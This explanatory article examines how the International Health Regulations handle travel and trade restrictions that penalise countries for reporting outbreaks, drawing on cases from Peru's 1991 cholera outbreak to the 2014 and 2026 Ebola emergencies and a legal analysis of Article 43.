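# Travel and trade restrictions that punish countries for reporting outbreaks

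## How are reporting an outbreak and keeping borders open connected?

The International Health Regulations (IHR) are the binding international rules on reporting and responding to the spread of disease across borders. They require a government that finds a dangerous outbreak on its territory to report it to the World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations. They also require other governments to avoid needless interference with travel and trade. The rules join these duties because an early warning lets every other country look for cases and prepare its hospitals, but the country that gives the warning may lose flights, tourists and export orders within days. Such losses penalize the country for reporting, even if no one intended them as punishment.

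The IHR rest on an exchange in which a country with an outbreak tells the others early and openly, and they refrain from excessive restrictions in return. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* (Bates, Moon and colleagues, 2026), a study of eight countries, calls this a compact between states that depends on mutual trust. A government that expects a ban has a reason not to report an outbreak, and if its neighbours expect that silence, they have a reason to close their borders on a rumour.

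### From the 1851 conference to the 1969 Regulations

Until the mid-nineteenth century, each state dealt with epidemics on its own. Trade and travel then grew in volume and speed, and in 1851 the French government convened the first International Sanitary Conference in Paris to agree common quarantine rules against cholera, plague and yellow fever. Fidler (2003), in *Emerging Trends in International Law Concerning Global Infectious Disease Control*, dates the international governance of infectious disease from that meeting. Because quarantine held up ships and cargo, most of the early conferences ended without agreement, and treaties followed only towards the end of the century.

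The bargain was unequal from early on. According to *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases* (Cash and Narasimhan, 2000), European governments feared that these diseases would reach them from the poorer countries where they mostly occurred. The poorer countries often failed to report outbreaks because they feared the repercussions.

In 1951 WHO issued a single set of International Sanitary Regulations, which its member states revised and renamed the *International Health Regulations* in 1969. The 1969 Regulations applied to four diseases: cholera, plague, smallpox and yellow fever. A national health administration had to notify WHO by telegram or telex within 24 hours of learning of a first case. (Notification is a government's official report to WHO of an event that may threaten other countries.) In exchange, Article 24 barred states from imposing stricter health measures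 on international traffic than the Regulations permitted.

The strictest measures allowed were fairly mild. No state could require vaccination against plague as a condition of entry. An aircraft from a plague area counted as healthy on arrival if the health authority found no human case and no infected rodent on board. Officials could treat cargo only if it came from an infected area and they had reason to think it was contaminated or likely to carry the disease.

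Part of this design discouraged reporting. Under Article 38, the measures that depended on arrival from an infected area applied to areas "notified by the health administration concerned". The affected country's own report therefore gave other states the right to apply those measures to its ships and travellers, while a government that did not report an outbreak had no infected area under the rules.

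The Regulations also covered only three diseases after smallpox was eradicated in the late 1970s. WHO could use only the information that governments gave it (Baker and Fidler, 2006, *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*), and it needed a government's consent to investigate an outbreak on the spot. It had no power to enforce either the duty to report or the limit on restrictions, and relied on persuasion for both.

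### What reporting cost Peru and India

In late January 1991 a Peruvian field team traced a rise in gastroenteritis at Chancay, on the coast north of Lima, to cholera. By 9 February hospitals had admitted 1,859 people with clinically diagnosed cholera, and 66 had died. Bolivia, Chile and Ecuador banned Peru's perishable foods. Argentina banned its fish and suspended a football match. Within two weeks of the outbreak's start the European Community had boycotted all Peruvian fish, and it later banned all imports from the country. The United States required cholera tests on every Peruvian food product.

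The medical case for these restrictions was weak. That April, WHO and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported that they knew of no cholera outbreak caused by imported food, and that cholera did not justify restricting travel. The embargoes continued anyway, and some European countries extended the fish ban to Colombia and Ecuador.

Cash and Narasimhan put Peru's losses in 1991 at more than US$770 million in trade and another US$150 million in tourism, figures they took from earlier publications. The French summary of the same article gives more than US$700 million for trade and tourism together, so the estimates are reliable only to about an order of magnitude. They also do not separate losses caused by the embargoes from business that foreign buyers and tourists would have withdrawn anyway. The head of Peru's chamber of tourism blamed news reports for the cancellation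 of half of all foreign bookings.

India's experience in 1994 is the more troubling of the two because its government reported the outbreak before it was sure. On 20 September, a hospital in the city of Surat admitted seven patients with what looked like pneumonia, and two died within a day. Their sputum samples contained bacilli that resembled plague bacteria. Officials declared an outbreak at once rather than wait a week for laboratory confirmation. India notified WHO as the Regulations required, examined departing travellers who had symptoms, and fumigated cargo at its ports.

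Perhaps half a million people fled Surat and its surroundings, and television carried the pictures abroad. Within a week of the first reports of plague, countries across Asia and the Eastern Mediterranean had stopped flights to and from India. Bangladesh, Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates refused all Indian foodstuffs. Italy embargoed all Indian goods at its ports, and Sweden cancelled textile shipments. WHO had asked for no restrictions. A WHO team later found evidence of a limited outbreak in Surat and no cases in India's major cities. An Indian institute reported that no case met WHO's bacteriological standard for plague.

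Cash and Narasimhan, again relying on other people's estimates, say most reports put the losses at over US$2 billion. Herten-Crabb and Moon (2017), in *Outbreak-Related Travel Restrictions*, give US$2.3 billion in lost travel and trade and about 2.2 million cancelled tourist trips. These totals cover the whole episode, including losses that would have occurred even if every foreign border had stayed open, such as those from the flight of people from Surat and from India's own emergency measures, which included closing schools. Only part of the sum is therefore a penalty for disclosure, and nobody has established how large that part is.

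There is much better evidence that the restrictions were excessive. WHO and CDC both thought so at the time. Cash and Narasimhan note that the United States had 14 confirmed plague cases and two deaths in 1994, and that Peru and Viet Nam each reported more confirmed cases than India over 1993 and 1994, but neither faced any restrictions as a result. The comparison is a little unfair to foreign officials, who did not have the laboratory results in the last week of September and were watching people flee a city. Those circumstances do not excuse the food bans and embargoes, which plainly exceeded the maximum measures allowed under the 1969 International Health Regulations.

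Neither country had a remedy under the Regulations. Peru sought compensation through the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, which suggests that it expected little from the health rules. Cash and Narasimhan predicted, but did not test, that other governments would probably be slower to report outbreaks after seeing India's losses.

### SARS and the revision of 2005

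In 1995 the World Health Assembly, the body through which member states govern WHO, started a revision of the Regulations. The revision was still unfinished in early 2003, when Fidler wrote that the old legal approach might be dying and noted that WHO was already working around it. WHO's outbreak network verified 578 outbreaks in 132 countries between July 1998 and August 2001. The network used unofficial sources that the Regulations did not allow WHO to use, and tracked many diseases that the Regulations did not cover.

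Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new and often fatal pneumonia, spread from Guangdong province in southern China. Lencucha and Bandara (2021), in *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*, summarise the scholar Huang's account of how the Chinese administration handled it. A report marked "top secret" reportedly waited three days because nobody authorised to open it was available. The city government of Guangzhou then announced too early that the disease was under control, and the public relaxed. After criticism followed, the provincial government stopped reporting on the disease, which further delayed word to WHO. Part of this was concealment, meaning that officials knowingly withheld or delayed a report, and part resulted from the bureaucracy's own secrecy rules.

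The 1969 Regulations did not require China to report SARS, because they covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The first alert came from the Global Public Health Intelligence Network, a system that scans news media for signs of outbreaks, and the Regulations gave WHO no authority to act on such information.

SARS also showed that a country could lose visitors on the advice of WHO, the organisation to which it was supposed to report outbreaks. WHO issued more than 20 travel advisories during the epidemic. At first it said that no restriction was necessary, but it later told travellers to postpone all non-essential journeys to Hong Kong, several Chinese provinces and Toronto. WHO's constitution gave it a general power to make recommendations, but the Regulations set out no procedure for such advice. They did not require WHO to raise a formal alarm first, consult the affected country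 or set a date for the advice to lapse.

Herten-Crabb and Moon, citing a 2008 study by Keogh-Brown and Smith, put losses in tourism, food and travel at more than US$15.8 billion, including US$8.5 billion in mainland China and US$4.3 billion in Canada. These figures cover the effects of the whole epidemic, so the cost of the Toronto advisory can't be separated out. Governments also went well beyond what WHO advised. At the peak, 110 countries had some restriction on travel to or from China, according to a count cited by Bates and colleagues.

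The World Health Assembly adopted the new Regulations on 23 May 2005, and they reflect the lessons of SARS. Instead of reporting only three listed diseases, countries now had to report any event that might become an international emergency, whatever its cause. They also had to report even a single case of SARS or of a few other diseases. WHO gained the right to use unofficial sources, but it now had to follow a set procedure when issuing emergency travel advice, which included consulting beforehand and setting an expiry date.

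### What happens now when a country finds an outbreak

States have amended the 2005 Regulations three times. The text that WHO lists as current took effect on 19 September 2025, but a state that rejected an amendment is still bound by the older wording. The descriptions of articles below follow WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024).

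Officials have 48 hours to assess an event. They use a decision instrument in an annex to the IHR, a set of questions such as how serious the event is and how likely it is to spread abroad, to judge whether it may be a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), the formal alarm that WHO's Director-General can declare. In the draft criteria that Fidler reviewed in 2003, the likelihood of travel and trade restrictions was itself a reason to report, so the events most likely to reduce a country's trade were among those it most clearly had to disclose. A single case of smallpox, polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza must be reported without weighing such criteria.

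Every state bound by the IHR must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment, through a national office that WHO can reach at all times. It must then keep supplying case numbers, laboratory results and details of control measures. The 24 hours run from the assessment, not from the first suspicious death, so a health ministry that is slow to hear of the first cases can notify WHO late and still meet the legal deadline.

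WHO need not wait for a government to report an outbreak. It may take up reports from doctors, journalists, aid organisations or other states, but before acting on them it must consult the country concerned and try to obtain verification. The government must then reply and hand over the public health information it has within 24 hours. WHO must also offer to help assess the outbreak. If the government refuses this help and the danger is great enough, the amended text says that WHO "should" share what it knows with other states, where the 2005 text used "may". WHO may keep a source confidential only where it can justify doing so, and Lencucha and Bandara worry that governments intent on controlling information could punish the people who supplied it.

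A country that reports gets some protection at this stage. WHO may not make a notification generally available to other states until at least one of these conditions is met: the Director-General has declared a PHEIC, WHO has confirmed international spread, control measures look unlikely to succeed, the country lacks the capacity to contain the outbreak, or the volume of travel and trade requires immediate international controls. This protection is limited, because it ends once the outbreak seriously threatens other countries. Still, it allows a government to ask for help with a small outbreak without announcing it to every trading partner.

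A PHEIC is an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The Director-General decides whether one exists, but must first consult the affected country and weigh the scientific evidence, the risk of spread, the risk of interference with international traffic, and the advice of an Emergency Committee of outside experts. If the Director-General and the country cannot agree within 48 hours, the matter goes through the committee procedure, and the country has no veto. Since the 2024 amendments, the Director-General must also determine whether a PHEIC is a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alarm for communicable diseases that threaten to overwhelm health systems in several states. Neither declaration gives WHO new power to enforce its advice.

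Once there is a PHEIC, the Director-General must issue temporary recommendations, which lapse after three months unless renewed. These can range from no special measures to refusing entry to people who are infected or may have been exposed. They should not restrict traffic more than a reasonably available alternative that would protect health equally well. The IHR define them as "non-binding advice", so no country, including the one with the outbreak, is obliged to follow them.

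The country with the outbreak therefore has to meet fixed deadlines, while the countries that might shut it out may lawfully decline to follow WHO's advice. Fidler warned in 2003 that the revision would replace a binding ceiling on restrictions with recommendations, which WHO could already make, and would leave irrational border measures as much of a problem as before. He was largely right about restrictions, though he also doubted that states would ever bind themselves to minimum standards of disease surveillance, and in 2005 they did. Article 43 replaced the 1969 ceiling. It lets a state adopt an additional health measure (one that goes beyond what WHO recommends, such as an entry ban) if it meets certain legal tests. The state must also inform WHO within 48 hours if the measure interferes with international travel or trade.

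## What does Article 43 allow a government to do?

Article 43 allows a government to go further than WHO advises without automatically breaching the IHR. Under its opening provision, the IHR "shall not preclude" states from taking their own health measures. Whether a government may close its border against WHO's advice depends mainly on its reasons and on what else it could have done.

Habibi, Hoffman and colleagues (2020) give the most detailed account of Article 43's wording in *The Stellenbosch Consensus on Legal National Responses to Public Health Risks*. These specialists in global health law read the article strictly, but they and their critics mostly agree on how it works.

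### Which measures count

The IHR never define "additional health measure", but paragraph 1 describes two kinds. The first achieves at least as much health protection as WHO's recommendations would, and includes entry bans on travellers from an affected country. The second includes measures that the IHR elsewhere forbid, such as turning a ship away from port on health grounds or requiring vaccination for entry. Article 43 allows a government to take these otherwise forbidden measures if it meets the article's conditions.

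WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) defines health measures as procedures to prevent the spread of disease or contamination, and excludes law enforcement and security measures. Several governments tried to use that exclusion during the West African Ebola epidemic. When WHO asked them to justify their restrictions, they replied that the restrictions were not "health-related" and so fell outside the IHR. Habibi and colleagues call this incorrect. They seem to be right, since a government that closes a border to keep out a virus is trying to prevent the spread of disease, whichever ministry signs the order.

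Article 43 mostly does not cover private decisions. An airline that cancels flights because its crews are afraid does not breach the IHR, though the affected country still loses the flights. The state is responsible only in special cases, for instance if it directed the cancellation or had given the airline governmental powers such as immigration control. A country can therefore be penalized for reporting an outbreak even if every government complies with Article 43.

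### The test of less restrictive alternatives

An additional measure must respond to a specific public health risk or to a PHEIC. It must comply with the country's own law, its other international obligations and the rest of the IHR. It must also not obstruct traffic more, or be more invasive or intrusive for the people affected, than any "reasonably available" alternative that would give "the appropriate level of health protection".

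The first step in applying this last test is to settle what level of protection the government wants. The next is to find other measures the government could really have used to reach that level, and compare how much each would disrupt travel and trade. Suppose a government bans arriving travellers to stop them from spreading a disease that can take up to three weeks to cause symptoms. If health workers could stop the spread just as well by checking each arrival daily for three weeks, the ban is unlawful. If the country has too few health workers to do this, daily checks are not "reasonably available" and the ban may pass.

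The weak point in Article 43 is the word "appropriate". In *Revisiting the Legality of Travel Restrictions under International Law during COVID-19*, Forman and Habibi (2022) accept that the IHR largely leave each state to decide what level of protection is appropriate. A government that refuses to accept even one imported case can therefore dismiss almost any less restrictive alternative as inadequate. Article 2 limits this freedom somewhat by requiring responses to be commensurate with the risk. Forman and Habibi add that a measure that gives no protection, or makes the outbreak worse, fails the test whatever level the state has chosen.

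### Science and WHO's advice

Paragraph 2 requires a government to base its decision on scientific principles, the available scientific evidence of a risk to human health, and any specific guidance or advice from WHO. If the evidence is insufficient, the government may use other available information, including information from WHO and other international bodies. The IHR define scientific evidence as information that provides "a level of proof" by established scientific methods, but they do not specify how much proof is enough.

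A government has to consider everything on this list, not just the items that suit it, but it only has to "base" its decision on them. The IHR use the stricter verb "conform" elsewhere, so Habibi and colleagues infer that states keep some latitude in what they conclude, which lawyers call a margin of appreciation. A government must consider WHO's advice but may reject it.

According to Habibi and colleagues, a government can rely on WHO's advice only if WHO has positively recommended something, so it cannot treat the absence of a warning against a ban as support. Forman and Habibi point out that paragraph 2 leaves out public perceptions, media accounts of the risk and political considerations, so these don't count as support either, although they often drive governments to close borders.

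### Duties after the measure takes effect

The remaining duties begin once the measure is in force, and the most urgent apply to measures that significantly interfere with international traffic. Under paragraph 3, this generally means refusing entry or departure to travellers, goods or vehicles, or delaying them for more than 24 hours. An entry ban qualifies, but a temperature check in an arrivals hall normally does not. However, Habibi and colleagues think a shorter delay could count if a government imposed it very widely.

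A government that interferes to this degree must inform WHO within 48 hours of starting the measure, unless a WHO recommendation already covers it. The government doesn't need permission first, so a ban can be in force for two days before WHO learns of it. The government must also give WHO its public health rationale and the relevant scientific information, which WHO shares with other states.

Negotiators softened this duty before they adopted it. A draft of September 2004 would have required states to provide "scientific justifications" when WHO asked for them. By January 2005 the phrase had become "public health rationale and relevant scientific information". A justification has to show that a decision was right, whereas a rationale only has to explain it, so the change may have been meant to lower the burden of proof. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a rationale without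 a scientific basis would defeat the purpose of asking for one.

After assessing the explanation, WHO may request that the government reconsider the measure, but cannot order the government to lift it. The government must in any case review the measure within three months against WHO's advice and the criteria in paragraph 2. The paragraph imposing this duty covers every additional measure, including those that barely disturb traffic, but does not require the government to publish the result.

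Under paragraph 7, the affected country may ask the government that imposed the restriction for consultations to clarify the science and seek a solution both accept. If the talks fail, Article 56 provides for mediation, an attempt by the Director-General to settle the dispute, and arbitration where the parties have accepted it. In 2020 Habibi and colleagues found no public record of any affected country using these procedures against an additional measure, and no court or tribunal had yet interpreted Article 43.

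### Canada's visa suspension in 2014

On 31 October 2014, twelve weeks after WHO declared the West African Ebola epidemic a PHEIC, Canada stopped processing visa applications from foreigners who had been in an affected country within the previous three months or intended to travel to one. Canadians and people who already held a visa were exempt. Separately, border officers sent every passenger who had been in Guinea, Liberia or Sierra Leone in the previous 21 days for a health screening and temperature check.

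Canada had pressed for limits on such restrictions in the 2005 revision, after WHO advised against travel to Toronto during SARS. Tony Clement, then Ontario's health minister, had gone to Geneva to protest against that advice. In 2014, as a federal minister, he defended the visa suspension as the act of "a sovereign nation with a duty to protect citizens".

Although the immigration department carried out the suspension, it was a health measure because its stated purpose was to prevent the spread of Ebola in Canada. It went beyond anything WHO had recommended. It also kept people out for much longer than 24 hours, so Canada had to notify WHO and give its rationale within 48 hours.

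The evidence of a risk to Canadians was weak. Ebola spreads through direct contact with an infected person's blood or other body fluids, not through the air. The affected countries accounted for 0.05 percent of international air travel, and 0.9 percent of that went to Canada, or fewer than five in every million international air journeys. An expert group at the Public Health Agency of Canada considered the risk of transmission in the country very low. Canada could fairly reply that paragraph 2 does not require the risk to be large, and that about 40 percent of the people diagnosed in this epidemic died. Even so, its own experts had given it little reason to suspend visas.

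WHO's advice did not support Canada's suspension. Throughout the emergency, WHO's Emergency Committee advised that there should be "no general ban on international travel or trade". In a teleconference on 9 November, WHO asked Canada to justify the suspension, and Canada answered that it was not a general ban. One senior WHO official agreed with that description. Isabelle Nuttall, WHO's director for alert and response, still argued that the suspension violated the spirit of the IHR. Because the suspension had exemptions, it may well have fallen outside the warning against general bans. That would mean only that WHO had not advised against it, and Canada still had to justify it on scientific grounds.

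Canada's best defence is that it chose a level of protection that allowed no avoidable risk from an unusually deadly disease. The IHR recognise each state's sovereign right to make its own health laws. The interference was also small, because very few people travelled from the affected countries to Canada. Airport screening was not an adequate substitute. During SARS, Canada carried out about 6.5 million airport screenings and referred some 9,100 travellers for further assessment, none of whom had SARS. Its public health agency then advised the government to rethink its screening because there was so little evidence for it.

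This is a reasonable argument for doing more than screening, but it does not support what Canada did. Ebola's incubation period is at most 21 days. A healthy applicant who had left Liberia ten weeks earlier could not have been incubating the virus, yet Canada would not process the application. A 21-day rule would have given the same protection against travellers who were still incubating the disease. Such a rule was available, since Canada's border officers already used 21 days as their cut-off.

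The exemptions weaken the defence further. The one for returning Canadians may be excusable, because a state can't easily shut out its own citizens. But Canada was also willing to admit foreigners from the same countries who already held visas, subject to checks at the border, so it evidently thought those checks gave enough protection in their case.

The suspension lasted thirteen months. From January 2015 the Emergency Committee urged states to repeal such measures, and Canada's own three-month review was due by the end of that month. An honest review could hardly have kept the three-month rule. Canada therefore breached Article 43, most clearly through the length of the three-month rule, though a 21-day suspension would have been a much closer case.

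### How much discretion does uncertainty give?

Canada's case is fairly easy to judge because doctors already knew how Ebola spreads and how long symptoms take to appear. Lawyers disagree more about new diseases, where a government may have to decide before anyone knows these things.

Habibi and colleagues developed their strict reading at a meeting in Stellenbosch, South Africa, in April 2019. The organisers had identified twenty scholars of public international law who devoted at least half their work to global health, and fourteen took part. They applied the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which words take their ordinary meaning in the light of a treaty's purpose. They concluded that a government may adopt an additional measure only with sufficient scientific evidence or supporting information from a competent international body. Scientists need not be unanimous, but the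 evidence must withstand scientific scrutiny and bear a rational and proportionate relation to the measure's aim. The statement carries weight as a careful scholarly reading, but it is not legally binding on governments.

In early 2020 sixteen scholars, including Forman and Habibi, argued on similar grounds that many COVID-19 travel restrictions violated international law. Forman and Habibi summarise the replies. Foster argued that Article 43 leaves states some discretion, or a "margin of appreciation", to go beyond WHO's recommendations, in keeping with their sovereign rights. Villarreal called the obligations "contingent" because their abstract wording makes them depend heavily on circumstances. Von Tigerstrom and Wilson thought some restrictions were easier to justify than others, depending on their design and on whether the country could carry out less restrictive measures.

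The wording supports these critics more than the consensus statement suggests. Where evidence is insufficient, paragraph 2 lets a government rely on "the available information including from WHO" and other international bodies. The word "including" means other information counts too, such as early reports from hospitals or the findings of the government's own scientists. Habibi and colleagues leave that word out when they restate the clause, and then treat information from an international body as the only substitute for sufficient evidence. Paragraph 2 also calls for evidence of a risk to health, which is much easier to find in the first week of an outbreak than evidence that closing a border will help.

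The strict reading is more convincing on whether a government needs evidence that a measure works. Under paragraph 1, a non-listed measure such as an entry ban has to "achieve" at least as much protection as WHO's recommendations, and the government has to compare it with the alternatives. The government cannot make that comparison without some evidence of what each option would do.

A government might appeal instead to the precautionary principle, which allows action against a serious threat before science has fully established it. The IHR never mention precaution, and Forman and Habibi think the IHR's definition of scientific evidence tends to exclude it. Yet in July 2021 WHO recommended "a precautionary approach" to countries that lacked the capacity to deal with new COVID-19 variants. It advised them to adopt stricter travel restrictions for a limited time, as long as these were proportionate.

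In January 2020, WHO's Emergency Committee recommended against travel restrictions. In February, WHO accepted that restrictions might have a public health rationale at the start of an outbreak, if governments kept them short and reconsidered them regularly. Governments have to take account of WHO's current advice, so the same ban can become easier or harder to defend as that advice changes.

The conduct of states has not settled the dispute either. Under the Vienna Convention, later practice can guide the interpretation of a treaty if it shows that the parties agree on what the treaty means. Habibi and colleagues found no consistent practice in the earlier emergencies they examined. Most states followed WHO's recommendations most of the time, and when some did not, others objected. In 2020 nearly every country restricted travel, but Forman and Habibi deny that Article 43 therefore permits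 unqualified restrictions in future outbreaks. They have a good legal reason, since international lawyers presume that states do not intend to amend a treaty through their conduct alone.

On balance, the text supports wide discretion for a short time. A government can defend a brief ban in the first weeks of an unknown disease even if the evidence for it is poor. That discretion narrows as doctors learn how the disease spreads, and by the three-month review at the latest, the government must bring its measure into line with their findings.

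### What human rights law adds

Under Article 43, a state's measures must comply with its other international obligations, including those under human rights law. Article 3 separately requires states to apply the IHR with full respect for dignity, human rights and fundamental freedoms.

This matters because the IHR uses "invasive" and "intrusive" narrowly. "Invasive" refers to such things as puncturing the skin, and "intrusive" to discomfort from close contact or questioning, so a refused visa is neither. If only those terms counted, alternative measures would be compared by how much they obstruct traffic, and keeping a family apart by closing a border would matter no more than delaying a container.

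The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows states to limit freedom of movement to protect public health if the limit is necessary and provided for by law. Scholars set out the conditions in 1984 in the *Siracusa Principles*. *How Did Human Rights Fare in Amendments to the International Health Regulations?* (Forman, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2024) explains that under these principles a restriction must have a basis in law, respond to a pressing public need, be proportionate to a legitimate aim, and be a last resort that uses the least restrictive means. A ban could therefore fail these conditions even if no milder measure would work as well, because the small amount of protection it gave did not justify the harm to the people affected.

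The argument is weaker against entry bans, because international law gives foreigners no general right to enter a country and states routinely treat them differently from citizens at the border. The *Siracusa Principles* are also not a treaty, and they call for states to have due regard to the IHR, so the reasoning is partly circular. Human rights law is more useful against restrictions that discriminate by race or origin, or that stop people from leaving a country or going home.

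Forman and Habibi go further, arguing that a state which restricts travel should support the economy and health response of the country it has shut out. This would considerably reduce the penalty for reporting an outbreak. But they rely on Article 44, under which states undertake to collaborate only "to the extent possible", wording too weak to create a duty to compensate anyone.

### What the 2024 amendments changed

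The 2024 amendments changed the consultation procedure in Article 43 but not its main tests. According to Forman, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the reforms did little about travel restrictions except let an affected country request confidential consultations, either with the state imposing them or through the Director-General. They present the right to consultation as new, but paragraph 7 already contained it in 2005. The amendments added only the confidentiality and the route through the Director-General. *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States Parties*, a summary of the amended rules by the public health organisation Resolve to Save Lives, lists that route alongside the existing 48-hour duty and the test of less restrictive alternatives. A state that rejected the amendments therefore faces the same limits on its restrictions as one that accepted them.

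The new route may help a small country that does not want to confront a large trading partner alone. But confidentiality may prevent other governments and the public from ever learning that the scientific case for a ban was weak.

Some of the provisions around Article 43 changed more. The marked-up text in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) shows a new paragraph in Article 18 about WHO's recommendations. These must now take into account, as appropriate, the need to facilitate travel, particularly by health workers and people in humanitarian or life-threatening situations, and to maintain supplies of food and health products. The paragraph is addressed to WHO and affects governments only indirectly, through their duty under Article 43 to consider WHO's specific advice. Article 3 now requires states to promote "equity and solidarity" when they implement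 the IHR, but the amendments do not define either term.

Meanwhile, the duty to report has grown. Opinio Juris' *The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2024), a commentary on an international law blog, notes that states may now have to notify WHO of clusters of severe respiratory disease whose cause is unknown. An event can count as serious even if very few or no people have fallen ill yet. A government may therefore have to report sooner and on less evidence, but the limits on how other countries may respond have not changed since 2005. In 2027, the World Health Assembly is due to review how the amended IHR are working, under its resolution adopting the amendments, *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024). That review is the next formal occasion to reconsider the limits.

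## What happened to the countries that reported Ebola in 2014 and 2026?

Governments in every region of the world shut out travellers from Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone during the West African Ebola epidemic. In 2026 several did the same to travellers from the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and Uganda. WHO advised against this both times. Researchers counted the restrictions of the earlier epidemic fairly thoroughly. The evidence from the later one includes a government's detailed written reasons for keeping its ban on a country that had already stopped its outbreak, which are rarer than such counts.

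### How many states went beyond WHO's advice in 2014?

When WHO declared the West African epidemic a PHEIC on 8 August 2014, it put most of the work on the affected countries. It asked them to check departing travellers for unexplained fever at every international airport, seaport and land crossing, and to keep people with Ebola and their contacts from travelling except for medical evacuation. WHO advised other states against general travel bans. It did not recommend that they screen arrivals, but asked those that did to share what they learned.

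*Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak* (Rhymer and Speare, 2016) seems to have been the first attempt to check how every state responded to a PHEIC. Between 9 March and 8 April 2015, Rhymer and Speare searched the web for the Ebola travel rules of all 196 States Parties, the states bound by the IHR. They stopped once they found a country's rules on an official government site. Otherwise, they turned to travel and news sites, and wrote to an embassy when the information was thin or contradictory. They got usable answers for 187 states.

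Fifty-eight states, or 31 percent, exceeded or disregarded WHO's advice. Of these, 43 refused entry to foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread Ebola transmission. The remaining 15 imposed other substantial restrictions. Eight demanded a medical certificate, six quarantined travellers, and Kazakhstan turned away citizens of the affected countries but admitted other foreigners who had worked there.

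Bans were most common in the Americas, where 15 of 35 states had one, and in Africa, where 18 of the 44 states with data did. Romania had the only ban among the 53 states of WHO's European region. Many of the other countries with bans were small islands, such as Dominica, Saint Lucia, Nauru and the Seychelles. A small island may well lack the staff to follow up every arrival for three weeks, which would give it a better argument under Article 43 than a rich country has.

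On 28 October 2014, three days before Canada's similar suspension, Australia stopped assessing visa applications from citizens of the affected countries. It later extended the rule to other foreigners who had recently been in those countries, and insisted that this was not a travel ban. Applicants could try again once they could show that they had spent 21 days elsewhere and did not plan to go back before their trip. This waiting period matched Ebola's incubation period better than Canada's three months did.

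The medical certificates offered little protection. A laboratory test may not detect Ebola until the third day of illness, so a traveller could obtain a genuine certificate before departure and fall ill two weeks after arrival. Iraq required a certificate from almost everyone who had been in an affected country but exempted diplomatic passport holders, even though they could also be infected.

The count of 43 bans is fairly reliable for what it covers. Rhymer and Speare found 26 of them on government websites and another 13 on travel websites, which may keep listing a ban after a government has lifted it. They searched seven months after WHO's declaration, so they left out any ban that had ended by then. They also could not determine how many people each ban kept out.

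Some of the 58 states may not have broken the law. Rhymer and Speare write that a general ban conflicts with the IHR, but the statement against general bans comes from WHO's non-binding advice, and they did not examine whether each state could justify its measure under Article 43. They also had to judge which measures were excessive. They present France as having adopted the advice in full, although it took the temperature of passengers on direct flights and ships, which WHO had not recommended. Of the 144 states that let travellers in, 85 screened them in some way.

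### WHO's log and the airlines

WHO also kept a log, which at the height of the epidemic held 570 reports or rumours of travel and transport measures in 69 countries without Ebola, according to *Outbreak-Related Travel Restrictions*. WHO decided that 470 of them described measures that did not interfere with travel, such as questionnaires and temperature checks. The other 100 needed investigation, and WHO judged 41 of those to be interference, including closed borders, compulsory quarantine and cancelled flights.

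WHO counted 41 reports of measures, while Rhymer and Speare counted 58 states, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Even so, WHO's figure is probably too low, because it compiled its log from web searches and from what states told it, and many states told it nothing. Some of the states that did report measures did not send the rationale that Article 43 requires for serious restrictions.

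Ebola seems to have frightened governments more than the 2009 influenza pandemic did. Of the 56 countries that told WHO how they had responded to the pandemic, two had closed their borders to citizens of affected states, and six had stopped at least one ship, aircraft or other means of transport because of illness on board. The surveys differ too much for an exact comparison, but 2 in 56 is a much smaller share than the 43 in 187 for Ebola.

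Airlines can do as much harm as governments. A government that refuses visas can make an exception for a nurse, but an airline that drops a route stops traffic in both directions, including the staff and equipment the affected country needs to end its outbreak. Herten-Crabb and Moon found little public information on what airlines decide in such emergencies, or why. Various bodies collect monthly figures on air travel and tourism, but none publishes them together during an epidemic. It is therefore unknown how much of West Africa's lost traffic was due to airlines' decisions.

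### What the restrictions cost Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone

The World Bank estimated that the three countries lost a total of US$2.8 billion. That figure does not separate losses caused by the restrictions from losses caused by the disease. By January 2016 WHO had counted 28,602 confirmed, probable or suspected cases and 11,301 deaths. An epidemic of that size would have kept people away from work and markets even if every border had stayed open.

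The number of bans is also a poor guide to the loss. Few Liberians travelled to Nauru or Saint Lucia, so bans there probably cost Liberia very little. A closed land border or a cancelled air route probably cost much more, because it also held up goods and workers.

A country can lose a lot of money even when few borders close, as Mexico did in 2009. Nearly a million travellers cancelled trips there because of the influenza outbreak, and tourism alone lost an estimated US$2.8 billion, the same as West Africa's total loss. Half of the 56 countries that answered WHO had advised their citizens not to travel to affected states. Travellers who cancel after reading such a warning or watching the news can cause most of the loss. Other governments' bans therefore probably caused less than half of West Africa's loss, though nobody can put a figure on it.

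### The first week of the 2026 emergency

The 2026 epidemic centred on Ituri province in the eastern DRC. Bundibugyo virus, a rare Ebola virus first identified in Uganda in 2007, caused the outbreak. It has no approved vaccine or treatment. Officials recognised the outbreak late and declared it on 15 May.

WHO's Director-General declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) on 17 May 2026, after consulting the DRC and Uganda. The Emergency Committee first met two days later. He concluded that the epidemic was not a pandemic emergency, the higher level of alarm added in 2024.

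The United States acted the next day. CDC's *Suspending the Right to Introduce Certain Persons* (2026) dates the first order to 18 May. For 30 days, it barred most foreigners who had been in the DRC, Uganda or South Sudan within the previous 21 days. It initially exempted lawful permanent residents (green card holders), according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CDC and DHS announce enhanced travel screening due to Ebola* (2026). On 22 May, CDC announced in *Update on Title 42 Order* (2026) that it would extend the ban to them. African health authorities warned that punitive measures could undermine the outbreak response, Gwarisa reported for the Zimbabwean outlet HealthTimes.

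WHO published its temporary recommendations on the same day as that extension. By then Uganda had reported two confirmed cases. Both had links to the affected part of the DRC, and neither patient was known to have infected anyone else. South Sudan had reported none.

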